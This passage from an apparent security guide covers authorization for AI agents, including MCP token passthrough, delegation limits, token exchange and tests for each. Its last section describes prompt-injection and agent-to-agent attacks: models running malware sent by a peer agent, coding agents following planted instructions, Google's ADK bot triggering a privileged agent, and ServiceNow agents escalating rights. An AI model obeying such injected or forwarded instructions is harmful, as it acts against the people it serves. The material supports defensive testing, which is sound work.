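The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added incremental scope consent (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The July 2026 revision deprecated an older way for clients to register themselves automatically, but it remains available for authorization servers that don't support web addresses as IDs (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

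Authorization is still optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a server that accepts every call without a token conforms to it. The current working draft of the next revision doesn't change this. The rules on audience and scope apply only to servers whose developers chose to support authorization, so the first test of any MCP server is a call without a token.

### Why MCP forbids token passthrough

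Suppose the travel company adds a payment tool, an MCP server between the billing agent and the payment system. The tool checks that the refunds staff have approved a refund and then calls the payment system. For that call, the tool has to use a separate token issued by the payment system's authorization server. Forwarding the token that came with the request would be easiest to write, but this is token passthrough, which MCP forbids.

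For passthrough to work, the payment system must accept the billing agent's token. The billing agent could then call the payment system directly and skip the approval check. The payment system's log might also show the billing agent as the caller when the request came from the tool, which would make a wrongful refund harder to trace.

Passthrough creates a confused deputy, a privileged program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose the payment system accepts connections only from the payment tool's machine. Someone who steals a token made for the payment system can't use it from outside. But if the tool doesn't check the token's audience, the thief can send the token to the tool, which forwards it. The payment system then accepts the request because it comes from the tool's machine.

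A tool can obey the ban on forwarding callers' tokens and still be a confused deputy. If a refund tool replaces every caller's token with its own all-purpose credential and doesn't check what each caller may do, it will issue refunds for callers who have no right to order them. Long chains of agents make this problem harder to avoid.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes another confused deputy, which needs no forwarded token. Suppose an MCP server gives agents access to an outside calendar service, and uses a single client ID there for all of them. An employee approves the server once, and the calendar service stores a cookie in the employee's browser so that it need not ask again. The attack then takes four steps:

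1. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, and gives the attacker's own website as the return address.
2. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this client.
3. The calendar service finds the cookie and skips its consent page.
4. The MCP server sends a login code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that works as the employee.

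The MCP server must therefore ask the user for consent itself, separately for each client, before it sends them to the calendar service. To test this, the tester approves one client as a fictional employee, registers a second client, and opens the second client's login link in the same browser. The server must then show a consent page that names the second client.

### Passthrough in the Nextcloud MCP server

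An open-source MCP server for Nextcloud, a file-sharing and office suite, had token passthrough in its default configuration. The Nextcloud MCP server's *ADR-005* (2025), a published record of a design decision, explains the fault. The server checked that a token was meant for it, then sent the same token on to Nextcloud. An optional setting already avoided this by exchanging the token for a new one. The developers removed the passthrough mode without a transition period, because the login feature was still experimental, and kept two replacements:

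| | Several audiences (default) | Token exchange (optional) |
|---|---|---|
| Token that reaches Nextcloud | The client's own token, which lists both services | A new token made for Nextcloud |
| Where a thief can use the client's token | At both services | Only at the MCP server |
| Expected delay | None | 50–100 milliseconds, or about 1 if the server has a saved token |
| What the login service must support | Tokens with several audiences | Token exchange |

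The default is an improvement because the token must name Nextcloud, and Nextcloud is responsible for checking that it does. But the MCP server still forwards the token it received from the client. According to the record, the default fully complies with MCP's June 2025 guidance. However, it appears to violate the July 2026 text, which requires a separate token for the next service.

It also has the weakness Campbell and colleagues warn about. When a bearer token has several audiences, any service that receives it can use it at the others. A thief who copies the client's token can also use it directly at Nextcloud and avoid any limits the MCP server places on its tools.

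Token exchange removes both problems and adds only a small delay. According to the record, a language model typically takes 2 to 10 seconds to respond, and the exchange accounts for 1–2% of the total. The record's figures give a wider range, from about 0.5% (50 milliseconds on top of 10 seconds) to 5% (100 milliseconds on top of 2). Either way, a user would hardly notice. These are estimates, and adding benchmarks to the automated tests is on the project's list of unfinished work.

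The exchange limits where the new token works but not what it permits. The sample code requests no particular scopes, with a comment that Nextcloud doesn't enforce them. The server also saves exchanged tokens for up to five minutes, so a tester should check how soon access ends after the original token is revoked.

The record cannot replace testing the server, because its code samples are inconsistent. One sample test requires the server to reject a token that lists only the MCP server as its audience, but the sample of the finished check accepts such a token. Another sample decodes a token with signature verification turned off, although the main verifier calls a signature check. These may be leftovers from earlier versions, and a reviewer can find out only by sending such tokens to the server.

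### What a scope cannot express

Even when a token has a narrow audience, the travel company must decide how finely to divide permissions within a service. It could use one broad scope for the billing agent, a separate scope for each tool, or a policy decision on each call, in which code checks the request against rules and current data.

| Approach | Example | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
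| Broad scope | `billing` | Callers with no business at the billing agent | One consent prompt and little upkeep |
| One scope per tool | `refund:status`, `refund:issue` | A caller that may check refunds but not order them | More prompts, and a new scope for every tool |
| Policy decision on each call | Allow a refund for this customer's booking, up to €100 in total | A refund for the wrong customer or above the limit | Rules, current data and a service that answers every call |

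A scope such as `refund` is a fixed label that the login service puts into the token before the caller has chosen a booking or an amount. The token therefore lets its holder refund any amount to any customer, unless the billing agent applies further rules.

The company could define a label such as `refund:K4T9:100`, which allows refunds of up to €100 on one booking. The front-desk agent would then need a new token for every booking, and the billing agent would have to parse the label. Two refunds of €100 would still each be within the limit. To enforce a total, the billing agent has to track what it has already paid, because a token issued earlier cannot contain that information. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a client request structured permissions with separate fields for details such as an amount. The billing agent would no longer have to parse a label, but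 it would still have to track the total.

MCP lets a server determine which scope a call needs based on the call's arguments, so the payment tool could require `refund:large` for any refund above €100. This still wouldn't restrict the caller to one customer.

A policy decision handles all of this if it is made in code, using the identity from the verified token and the amount in the actual payment call. The decision can still be wrong if a rule contains a mistake or the booking data is out of date. If the policy service is down, the billing agent has to refuse refunds until the service recovers. The tester should switch the service off in the isolated copy and confirm that no refund reaches the ledger.

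Fine-grained permissions also give people more prompts to approve. If 12 tools each have their own scope and the client requests each scope when it first needs it, a person may see 12 prompts instead of one. If every refund needed approval, someone handling 200 a day at ten seconds each would spend about 33 minutes a day on prompts, and would probably soon stop reading them. According to the Model Context Protocol, people also decline prompts that list too many scopes, so it lets servers bundle scopes that are commonly used together. Policy rules avoid most of these prompts, but someone has to maintain the rules.

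Two of MCP's rules can lead to broad tokens. If a server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope the server lists, and listing them all is a common mistake. When a client later needs another permission, it requests the new scope along with all those it requested before. Once the billing agent has needed a high-risk scope for one task, its later tokens may still include that scope. The tester should therefore inspect both the agent's first token and the tokens it holds after a day of normal work.

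### Counting tool-minutes

A rough way to compare tokens is to multiply the number of tools that each one opens by the minutes it lasts:

```
24-hour token, 12 tools:   24 × 60 × 12 = 17,280 tool-minutes
5-minute token, 1 tool:          5 × 1  =      5 tool-minutes
```

By this measure, a thief who copies the long-lived token just after issue gets 3,456 times as much access. The measure helps find the worst tokens in an inventory, but it gives a minute of access to currency conversion the same weight as a minute of access to refunds. It also doesn't account for how fast a program can act. A program that orders one refund a second can order 300 in five minutes unless another rule stops it.

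Renewal matters even more, because an agent that uses all 12 tools all day would need 3,456 five-minute tokens, which add up to the same 17,280 tool-minutes. Short, narrow tokens limit what an attacker can do with one stolen token, but they don't limit what the agent can do over the day. An attacker who controls the agent through prompt injection can use each new token as the agent receives it.

Someone who steals a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens, may be able to obtain access tokens of their own. For clients that cannot keep a secret, such as an app on a user's computer, MCP requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token when the client uses it. The tester should try a refresh token that has been replaced and confirm that the server rejects it.

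The sum also leaves out audience and key binding. A thief can do more with a 5-minute token than the sum indicates if three services accept it. When key binding is properly enforced, a thief can't use a stolen token without its key.

### Testing the four limits

Each of these tests starts with a valid token that the receiver accepts, and then changes one thing:

| Test | What the tester sends | Required result |
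|---|---|---|
| Wrong server | Server A's token to server B | 401 |
| Missing scope | A token with one scope removed | 403 for calls that need the scope; other calls succeed |
| Expired token | The same token just before and just after the cut-off | Success, then 401 |
| Revoked token | The same token every ten seconds after revocation | 401 within the time the company has set |
| Missing key | A key-bound token without a proof, then as a bearer token, then with a proof signed by another key | 401 each time |
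| Passthrough | A valid call through the payment tool, with a recorder in place of the payment system | The recorder receives a different token |
| Token for the next service | The payment system's token to the payment tool | 401, and nothing reaches the recorder |

Three servers check tokens from the company's login service. The wrong-server test sends a token issued for each server to the other two, so it has 3 × 2 = 6 versions. The token issued for server A must carry a scope that server B would accept. Otherwise, server B may refuse it for lack of permission, and the test won't show whether server B checks the token's audience.

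For the missing-scope test, the tester removes one scope at a time and tries every tool with each reduced token. With 12 tools and one scope per tool, this takes 12 × 12 = 144 calls. The 12 calls to tools whose scope was removed must fail, and the other 132 must succeed. If a different call fails, the server has linked a scope to the wrong tool. Some servers treat a broad scope as including narrower ones, so the tester should first find out whether `refund:issue` is meant to cover `refund:status`.

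After a 403, MCP clients that act for a person should request the missing scope and then repeat the call. If the login service grants that scope without anyone's approval, the refused refund goes through a few seconds later. The tester should let the client finish its retries before checking the ledger, and record who approved any new permission.

The expiry test has to allow for differences between clocks. If the billing agent tolerates a difference of 60 seconds, the tester should send the token 50 seconds after it expires and again at 70 seconds. The agent should accept the first call and refuse the second.

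The revocation test measures how long a receiver keeps accepting a token after it is revoked, and the company has to compare that delay with a limit set in advance. A receiver that verifies tokens without contacting the login service may accept a revoked one until it expires. That may be tolerable for a five-minute token, but it is a serious finding for a 24-hour token with `refund:issue`. The tester should also revoke the refresh token and confirm that the client cannot obtain another access token.

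## Passing authority from one agent to the next

Narrow tokens limit a single call, but a refund order may pass through several agents with different permissions. Suppose the travel company now lets its refunds staff order small refunds through the front-desk agent. An order goes from an employee to the front-desk agent, then to the billing agent and the payment tool. The employee may refund up to €500. The front-desk agent may pass on orders of up to €100, because strangers can write to it. The billing agent may pay out up to €5,000, because it also handles cancelled group bookings.

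A refund ordered this way should stay within all three limits, so it can be at most €100. If the payment tool checks only the billing agent's permissions, the limit rises to €5,000. Anyone who controls the front-desk agent could then order refunds of up to fifty times the limit the company intended.

### Three ways to make the next call

The billing agent can call the payment tool in its own name, in the employee's name, or in its own name on the employee's behalf. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) calls the second case impersonation, because the token names only the employee and the payment tool cannot distinguish the agent from the employee. It calls the third case delegation, because the token names both.

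Suppose the employee orders a refund of €300, and both agents forward it without checking the amount. The result depends on the token that the billing agent presents:

| Who the token names | Limit at the payment tool | €300 refund | Names in the payment log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing agent only | €5,000 | Paid | Billing agent |
| Employee only (impersonation) | €500 | Paid | Employee |
| Both (delegation) | €500, the smaller of €500 and €5,000 | Paid | Employee and agents |
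| Both, with a stated limit of €100 | €100 | Refused | Employee and agents |

To preserve the front-desk agent's €100 limit, the login service has to write it into the token. Naming everyone in the token is not enough, and writing in the limit would work under impersonation too.

Delegation adds a better record of who ordered an action. If the billing agent acts only in its own name, the company has to compare several logs to find out who ordered a refund. Under impersonation, the log attributes the refund to the employee even if an agent ordered it because of prompt injection.

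The billing agent should still act in its own name for some tasks. A nightly check of the accounts isn't done on any user's behalf, and the currency tool's supplier doesn't need to know which employee wanted an exchange rate.

### How a token exchange works

The standard for token exchange is RFC 8693, the document by Jones and colleagues. In the refund chain, an exchange works as follows:

1. The front-desk agent sends the order to the billing agent with a token that names the employee as the subject and the front-desk agent as the actor, and sets a limit of €100.
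2. The billing agent sends this token to the login service as the `subject_token`, which identifies the person it acts for. It adds its own token as the `actor_token`, which identifies the agent that will use the new token, and names the payment tool as the target.
3. The login service authenticates the billing agent, validates both tokens, and decides whether its policy allows the exchange.
4. The login service issues a new token for the payment tool. The sample token in the standard lasts one minute.

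The new token might read:

```
{"iss": "travel-company-login", "aud": "payment-tool",
 "sub": "refunds-employee-7",
 "scope": "refund:issue",
 "authorization_details": [
   {"type": "refund", "booking": "K4T9", "max_eur": 100}],
 "act": {"sub": "billing-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "front-desk-agent"}},
 "exp": 1796472000}
```

The `actor_token` is optional, and the login service determines whether the new token names an actor. A tester should therefore decode the token that reaches the payment tool instead of inferring its contents from the request.

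The standard also lets the operator decide whether the login service authenticates the agent that requests an exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others. The tester should present a copy of the front-desk agent's token to the login service, first without client credentials and then with the airline agent's credentials. The login service must refuse both requests.

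### Which claims the payment tool enforces

The nested `act` claims record the chain. The outer claim names the current actor, the billing agent, and the inner claim names the front-desk agent, which acted earlier. Under RFC 8693, a service deciding on access may consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information.

| Claim | What the payment tool does with it |
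|---|---|
| `aud`, `exp`, `scope`, `authorization_details` | Enforces them |
| `sub` | Applies the employee's permissions |
| Outer `act` | Can apply the billing agent's permissions |
| Inner `act` | Records it in the log |

A payment tool that looked up the front-desk agent's limit from the inner claim would get the right answer, €100, but it would break the standard. The login service therefore has to calculate the limit at each exchange, taking the smaller of the limit in the incoming token and the limit of the agent that will act next:

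```
token for the front-desk agent's call:   min(500, 100)  = 100
token for the billing agent's call:      min(100, 5000) = 100
```

For permissions without amounts, the login service keeps only those that appear on both lists. If the incoming token permits refunds and passport notes, and the billing agent may issue refunds and convert currency, the new token should permit only refunds.

RFC 8693 does not require this calculation. It suggests restricting scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but a login service can issue a wider token than it received and still comply. A supplier's statement that it supports token exchange is therefore no evidence that rights shrink along a chain.

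### Tokens that a holder can only narrow

Some tokens let each holder add a limit without contacting the login service. Google researchers introduced one such design, macaroons, in 2014. A macaroon is a list of conditions with a value that protects the list. The issuer computes the first value with a secret root key, and each new condition goes through a keyed hash, H, with the previous value as the key:

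```
s0 = H(root key, "refund token 81")
s1 = H(s0, "amount at most 500")
s2 = H(s1, "amount at most 100")
s3 = H(s2, "amount at most 5000")
```

Each holder passes on all the conditions but only the latest value in the series. The payment tool has the root key, so it can recompute the whole series and compare the result with the value it received. It then checks every condition. A refund of €300 fails the second condition, which sets a limit of €100, and the billing agent's "at most 5000" does not override that limit. To remove the limit, the billing agent would need `s1`, which it never received and cannot work out from `s2`.

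The front-desk agent must not receive `s1` either. The employee's program has to add the €100 condition to the €500 macaroon before handing it over, because a hijacked front-desk agent would leave the condition out.

As with HS256, any service that can check a macaroon can also make new ones. Biscuit, a newer design, avoids this by using public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of conditions, and each block contains the public key for checking the next. The token also carries the private key that matches the last block's public key, so its holder can add a block but cannot alter earlier ones. A service needs only the issuer's public key to check the whole chain.

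Neither design stops the billing agent from ignoring the narrowed token and paying the refund with its own €5,000 authority. The company can restrict that authority to jobs that no user requested, and the payment tool can require an employee's token for everything else. Adding a condition to a token also leaves no entry in the login service's log, because the holder adds it locally.

The tester should delete the last condition from one token but keep its final value. In a second token, the tester should add a condition that the payment tool does not recognise. The tool must refuse both tokens. If the tool ignores unknown conditions, a holder may believe it has narrowed a token when the new limit has no effect.

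### Limits and users that disappear along the way

Four refund orders show which limits still apply at the end of the chain. The tester sends each through both agents, with any checks on the amount inside the agents switched off in the isolated copy, and reads the result from the fake payment service's ledger:

| Order | Required result | What it means if the refund goes through |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | Paid | The chain works for valid orders |
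| €101 | Refused | The front-desk agent's limit is missing |
| €501 | Refused | The employee's limit is missing too |
| €5,001 | Refused | Not even the billing agent's limit applies |

If the front-desk agent's lower limit works, it will block these orders even when the employee limit is missing. The tester should therefore repeat the test with an employee who may refund only €50, and then with a billing agent that may pay only €20. An order for €51 must fail in the first test, and an order for €21 must fail in the second. The tester should also have the billing agent ask the login service to exchange a €100 token for a €500 one. The service may refuse or issue a new token, but that token must not exceed €100.

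Systems often lose track of the original user when work pauses and resumes. For example, the billing agent may put a refund order in a queue, and a second program may pick it up an hour later, when the employee's token has expired. If that program uses its own token, the refund goes through under the program's limit instead of the employee's, and the log no longer shows the employee's name. To test this, two fictional employees order the same €60 refund through the queue, one with a limit of €500 and the other with a limit of €50. The ledger should show only one refund, under the name of the employee with the €500 limit.

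A program can also name a user who never asked for anything. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) lets a program that starts a job request a token by sending an unsigned JSON object that names the user. The service that issues the token has to authenticate the program and decide whether it may name that user, but the draft leaves the policy to each operator. If the company adopts this scheme, the tester should have the front-desk agent send such an object with a refunds manager's name in it and confirm that the service refuses to issue a token.

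### Two delegations joined into one

Suppose the front-desk agent receives an employee's token for a refund, and the airline's agent later presents its own token when reporting a cancelled flight. An attacker who controls the front-desk agent sends both to the login service, with the employee's token as the `subject_token` and the airline's as the `actor_token`. Both tokens are genuine, so if the login service validates each one separately, it may issue a token that lets the airline's agent act for the employee, who never agreed to that.

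RFC 8693 requires the login service to validate both tokens but leaves the check that they belong together to local policy. The employee's token can include an optional claim, `may_act`, that names the front-desk agent as the only permitted actor, so that the login service refuses the airline's agent. Because `may_act` identifies the agent but not the task, the login service also needs a task identifier if the employee has two tasks open with the same agent.

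Another check is whether the incoming token was meant for the agent presenting it. If the employee's token lists the front-desk agent as its audience, the billing agent should not be able to exchange it.

Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors over several exchanges. They propose six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the related problem that different kinds of token represent actors inconsistently. It uses `client_id` to identify the registered client, `sub` for the person or program that gave the authority, and `act.sub` for the actor that uses it. A company that confuses these fields may apply one agent's limit to another.

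To test for joined chains, the tester opens two tasks, each for a different fictional employee and with a different agent permitted to act. The tester confirms that the login service accepts the matching pair of tokens from each task, then swaps the actor tokens. The service must refuse both mixed pairs. A second version uses one employee and one agent for both tasks, so only the task identifier differs. The tester tries to use the authority from the first task on the second task's booking, and the payment tool must refuse.

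### Revocation that stops at the first token

An exchange normally leaves the old token valid and creates a separate new one. Jones and colleagues note that passing on a revocation is not a general property of token exchange, so each company has to build it. Without it, five-minute tokens can last much longer than five minutes:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The employee's token is issued, valid until 12:05 |
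| 12:01 | The front-desk agent exchanges it for a token valid until 12:06 |
| 12:02 | The company revokes the employee's token |
| 12:05 | The billing agent exchanges the front-desk agent's token for one valid until 12:10 |
| 12:10 | The payment tool stops accepting the last token |

The payment tool accepts refunds for eight minutes after the revocation. Further token exchanges could extend this period again. The login service can prevent this by never letting a new token expire later than the one it replaces. To end access sooner, the service has to record which token each new one came from, revoke all the related tokens together, and make sure the revocation reaches the payment tool.

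Macaroons and Biscuit make part of revocation easier. A narrowed token still contains the original token's identifier, so a payment tool that rejects that identifier also rejects every token derived from the original. The company still has to send the list of revoked identifiers to every service that checks tokens.

The tester should revoke the employee's token before the first exchange, between the first and second, and after the second. Each time, the tester requests another exchange and sends the payment tool a harmless status request every ten seconds. The login service must refuse the exchange, and the payment tool must stop accepting the last token within the time the company has set. The tester should also check whether an exchange returned a refresh token, which could restore access after the other tokens expire. RFC 8693 permits refresh tokens for work that continues when the user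 is absent.

### Approvals during an A2A task

The employee may want to approve a €300 refund that the front-desk agent has no authority to pass on. A2A has a task state for this, `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The billing agent pauses the task and explains what authorization it needs. The front-desk agent can pause its own task in the same way, which sends the request back to the employee. The employee can then approve up to €500 without relying on the front-desk agent's authority.

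The A2A Protocol specification requires the billing agent to receive the resulting credential outside the A2A conversation by default. If the agents arrange to send it through the chain, every agent along the way may be able to read it. For credentials sent this way, the specification therefore recommends binding the credential to the agent that asked for it, and encrypting it if it contains sensitive information.

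*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an open project for agent identity and discovery, quotes the rule that agents "MUST NOT treat" entering the paused state as authorization for any operation. Agents also must not assume that a credential obtained in this state covers later messages in the same task. A2A leaves it to the agent, the credential's issuer or an extension to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it.

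Ghumare presents these rules as part of version 1.0, but AGNTCY attributes them to the working draft that came after it. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent built to version 1.0 follows them.

The billing agent may resume work as soon as it has the credential, without telling the front-desk agent. The tester therefore has to watch the ledger as well as the task. After confirming that a genuine approval leads to exactly one refund of €300, the tester tries the following:

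- **Message instead of an approval.** While the task is paused, the front-desk agent writes that the employee has approved. The billing agent must not pay.
- **Changed details.** The employee approves €300 for one booking, and the front-desk agent then changes the amount or the booking. The payment tool must refuse the changed order.
- **Second refund.** After the approved refund, the front-desk agent orders another for the same amount, first in the same task and then in a new one. Both must wait for a new approval.
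- **Refusal.** The employee rejects the request or doesn't answer. The ledger must stay empty.

An approval is easier to enforce if the credential specifies the booking, amount and task. An individual proposal posted with the IETF takes this approach. The client sends a challenge to an authorization server, which obtains any approval it needs and issues a token that describes the approved operation. The payment tool would still have to record used tokens, because a precise description doesn't prevent a second use.

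AGNTCY has software that checks tool calls against a company's rules and can ask a person to approve a call. The notification shows the caller, the service called and the tool. The tester should check whether it also shows the booking and the amount, since without the amount an employee cannot tell a €30 refund from a €300 one.

These rules are harder to apply between two A2A agents than between an agent and a tool. An MCP call names the tool, but an A2A message has no field for the skill the caller wants, so the receiving agent infers it from the text. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions. If a receiver treated it as a grant of permission, the front-desk agent could gain rights by declaring them. The extension is not yet registered, but any company that builds something similar should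 test it with a declaration that goes beyond what the caller's token allows.

### How far the proposals have got

Transaction tokens are the most advanced of the IETF drafts discussed here. They work within a trust domain, a group of systems with common security rules, such as the travel company's own agents. A token service turns the incoming access token into a short-lived one that carries the details of a single transaction:

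```
{"aud": "travel.example", "txn": "t-90c2",
 "sub": "refunds-employee-7", "scope": "refund.issue",
 "req_wl": "front-desk-agent",
 "tctx": {"booking": "K4T9", "amount": 40, "currency": "EUR"},
 "iat": 1796471700, "exp": 1796471760}
```

Each agent passes this token on unchanged. The billing agent can't raise the amount to €400 without breaking the signature, so the order stays fixed along the chain, unlike a limit that each agent could lower. The draft also requires narrowing, which RFC 8693 does not. The token service must not grant more scope than the incoming token had, and must refuse if it cannot determine that scope. A replacement token may permit fewer actions but not more.

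The token's audience is the whole trust domain, so any internal service that receives the token could present it to another. Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge that the tokens do not resist replay. A service can refuse a `txn` value it has already seen, but this may not be feasible if several copies of the service share no memory. Services must ignore claims they don't understand, so if the company put its €100 limit in a new claim, an older payment tool would ignore the limit and could still accept the token.

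*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes a different exchange for calls to another organisation. An employee logs in through the company's login service. The billing agent's program trades the proof of that login for a signed grant addressed to the currency supplier's authorization server, which decides what access token to issue. The employee doesn't have to approve the connection at the supplier, and the company's login service can refuse it.

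This works only if the supplier already trusts the company's login service to sign in employees. The supplier also controls its own access tokens, so the company can stop issuing grants but may not be able to cancel a token the supplier has already issued. The tester should remove a fictional employee's access and measure how long the supplier's token keeps working.

Several individual drafts deal specifically with agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) applies transaction tokens to agents without creating a new token type. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) defines a separate protocol with four ways for an agent to gain access to a resource. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (IETF, 2026) defines delegation as transferring a subset of privileges, which would rule out the jump to €5,000. Anyone can post an individual draft, so a draft's existence does not show that anyone uses its design.

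*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a broader academic proposal that covers identity, discovery, permissions and audit records. It proposes signed credentials that set a ceiling on an agent's capabilities. The ceiling can only fall as the agent passes from its developer to its operator, through an endorsement stage, and into use. A later mistake in a policy file could not raise it, provided that every service checks the credentials. The ceiling alone would not solve the refund problem, because the billing agent legitimately needs €5,000 for other work. InterSAGE relies on delegation chains for that problem, with permissions that also narrow at each step.

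Zou and colleagues criticise rival designs, including one based on Biscuit, for enforcing limits when a call arrives instead of signing them into the agent's credential when it is issued. The criticism does not fit Biscuit itself well, because its limits are also signed into the token and a service's own policy cannot override a failed condition. Zou and colleagues also do not show that InterSAGE works better in practice, since they leave detailed proofs, performance benchmarks and production experience to later publications.

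| Proposal | What it would add to the refund chain | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | A new token for each service, with an optional record of the actors | Published standard, January 2020 |
| Transaction tokens | A fixed amount and booking within one company | Working-group draft of 30 July 2026; consensus reached, write-up pending |
| Identity assertion grants | Access to a supplier through the company's login service | Working-group draft of 21 May 2026 |
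| Prasad and colleagues | Rules for preserving and checking the chain | Individual draft of June 2026; no known deployment |
| McGuinness | Consistent names for the user, client and actor | Individual draft of April 2026; no known deployment |
| Raut, Hardt and AAP | Rules or protocols designed for agents | Individual drafts of 2026; no known deployment |
| AGNTCY's task-bound token | An approval tied to one task and action | Illustrative design; AGNTCY does not issue it |
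| InterSAGE | Signed ceilings and delegation chains that narrow | Positioning paper of August 2026; no known deployment |

The delay these checks would add is uncertain. By the Nextcloud developers' estimate, the two exchanges in the refund chain would add 100–200 milliseconds. Adding a condition to a macaroon should take much less time, because it needs only one local hash and no network request. The company can measure the delay from the exchanges in the isolated copy by timing the same €40 refund with and without them.

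## When agents obey other agents without checking

Limits on delegated rights protect the company only if the billing agent uses the token that contains them. If the agent treats a forwarded refund order as an ordinary task and pays the refund with its own credentials, those limits don't apply.

### How a request gains authority

A stranger's order for €300 could get through like this:

1. The stranger sends the front-desk agent a message that presents the refund as a routine step in handling a complaint.
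2. The front-desk agent's model follows the message and writes a task for the billing agent. Its program attaches a genuine token and, if the company signs messages, a valid signature.
3. The billing agent's code verifies both and lets the task in, because the front-desk agent may send it tasks.
4. The billing agent's model reads the task and decides to pay. Nothing in the text shows that a stranger is behind it.
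5. The billing agent calls the payment tool with its own token. The tool recognises a caller that may pay up to €5,000, and pays.

The order gains authority in step 5, when the billing agent uses its own credentials instead of the front-desk agent's. The signature can't prevent this, because the front-desk agent did send the message and nobody has altered it.

The same thing can happen without prompt injection. The front-desk agent might misread an honest complaint, or a thief might send the task using credentials stolen from that agent. In each case, the billing agent's model could still refuse in step 4, or the payment tool's code could in step 5.

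### How often models obey a peer

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 language models would install and run malware on a virtual machine. The harmful command reached the models in three ways: a user typed it, the agent retrieved a document that hid it in tiny white text on a white background, or one agent read such a document and passed the command to a second agent with access to the machine.

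| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by a user | 17 of 18 | 94.4% |
| Hidden in a retrieved document | 15 of 18 | 83.3% |
| Sent by a peer agent | 18 of 18 | 100% |

The study tested each model with six prompts per route, ran each prompt up to three times, and counted a model as vulnerable if any run succeeded. The percentages therefore show the share of models a persistent attacker could exploit, not how often a single request works. The most effective prompt overall succeeded in 85.2% of cases, or 46 of the 54 combinations of model and route. It worked on all 18 models by the peer route, so it succeeded in 28 of the 36 combinations (78%) for the other two routes.

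The differences between the routes come from three models, Llama 4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three refused the command when it came in a document and obeyed it when a peer agent sent it. Only Llama 4 also refused it when a user typed it, so the totals are weak evidence that models obey agents more readily than users.

Lupinacci and colleagues' experiment shows that dividing the work between two agents removed the remaining refusals, but not that the models deferred to the sender because it was an agent. The researchers kept the agents' internal structure the same and concluded that trust between agents was the only relevant factor, but the agents' roles and the wording of the request also changed. The first agent only had to pass the command on, and the second agent's whole job was to carry out the first agent's instructions. The second agent also received the bare command, without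 the urgent, manipulative wording used on the other routes, which may have prompted some of the refusals. To show that kind of deference, an experimenter would have to change only the sender and keep the text, the role and the tools the same.

A smaller follow-up suggests that the tool matters at least as much. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three of the models a tool meant only to check whether another machine responds. The typed and document routes still worked, because the models added the harmful command to the machine's address and the tool ran both. All three attacks by the peer route failed, because the second agent took only the address from the message. With a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the peer route worked on all three models.

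The agents had minimal instructions and no special warnings about security, and the newest models dated from July 2025. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* reports a test of newer models by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. The institute planted instructions in the files of a software library and asked coding agents to review its security. The planted instructions could lead Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to run a harmful program, in modes that let the agents approve their own commands. This test resembles the document route, and it shows that newer models can still follow planted text. It doesn't show how they treat instructions from another agent, so a company has to measure that on the model it uses.

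### The public bot in Google's repository

*I'll Just Call You* (2026), by Lisichkin of the security company Pillar Security, describes a case in the GitHub repository of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a set of tools for building agents. Outsiders can propose changes to the repository's code through pull requests, and the maintainers decide which ones to merge.

One agent sorted incoming pull requests, and anyone could write the text it read. A second agent followed instructions in any comment that began with a certain command, if a trusted account had posted it. The first agent posted through an account called adk-bot, which had the status of a human collaborator, so its comments could start the second agent.

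Lisichkin reproduced this arrangement in a test project. The sorting agent's model ignored the first injected instructions, but followed them once they looked like a step in the project's contribution rules. The sorting agent's comment then started the second agent. GitHub's check on the author was correct, since the comment did come from adk-bot.

The second agent's token could edit comments and submit or dismiss reviews, but it could not change code, so Lisichkin's scenario depends on deceiving a maintainer. The attacker fakes a request for an automated review and a reply approving the change, and a maintainer who believes them merges harmful code. Google hardened the repository but paid no reward, because a maintainer still had to merge the change and Google's reward programme excludes attacks that need such deception.

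Soon after the discovery, Google added two more agents with the same weakness. One analysed issues reported by outsiders, and its comments could trigger the other, which wrote fixes. A filter let the fixing agent run only two programs, but one of those can launch others. An outsider's issue could therefore lead to arbitrary code running on the agent's machine, where it could access adk-bot's long-lived token and a Google Cloud key. Lisichkin could not establish whether the token allowed changes to the main code. Google said that changes in this repository went through a further internal review before reaching its codebase, and it confirmed a fix on 21 July 2026.

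Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The faulty settings were in production, but Lisichkin demonstrated the hand-off between agents in the test project. Lisichkin reports no successful attack by anyone else, but outsiders were already trying to attack the system, and one researcher had made the sorting agent print a marker the researcher chose.

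A script can test such a gate without prompt injection. In the isolated copy, it posts the trigger comment from the public agent's account, with a harmless marked instruction. The privileged agent must not start, regardless of how easily prompt injection could make the public agent write that comment.

### ServiceNow's agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle requests from staff and customers. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni reported that ServiceNow's agents could, by default, find and call other agents in the same team. A user with few rights could leave instructions in a record. When a user with more rights asked an agent to work on that record, the agent could call a more powerful agent to carry out the instructions with the second user's rights. ServiceNow replied that its agents were working as intended and clarified its documentation.

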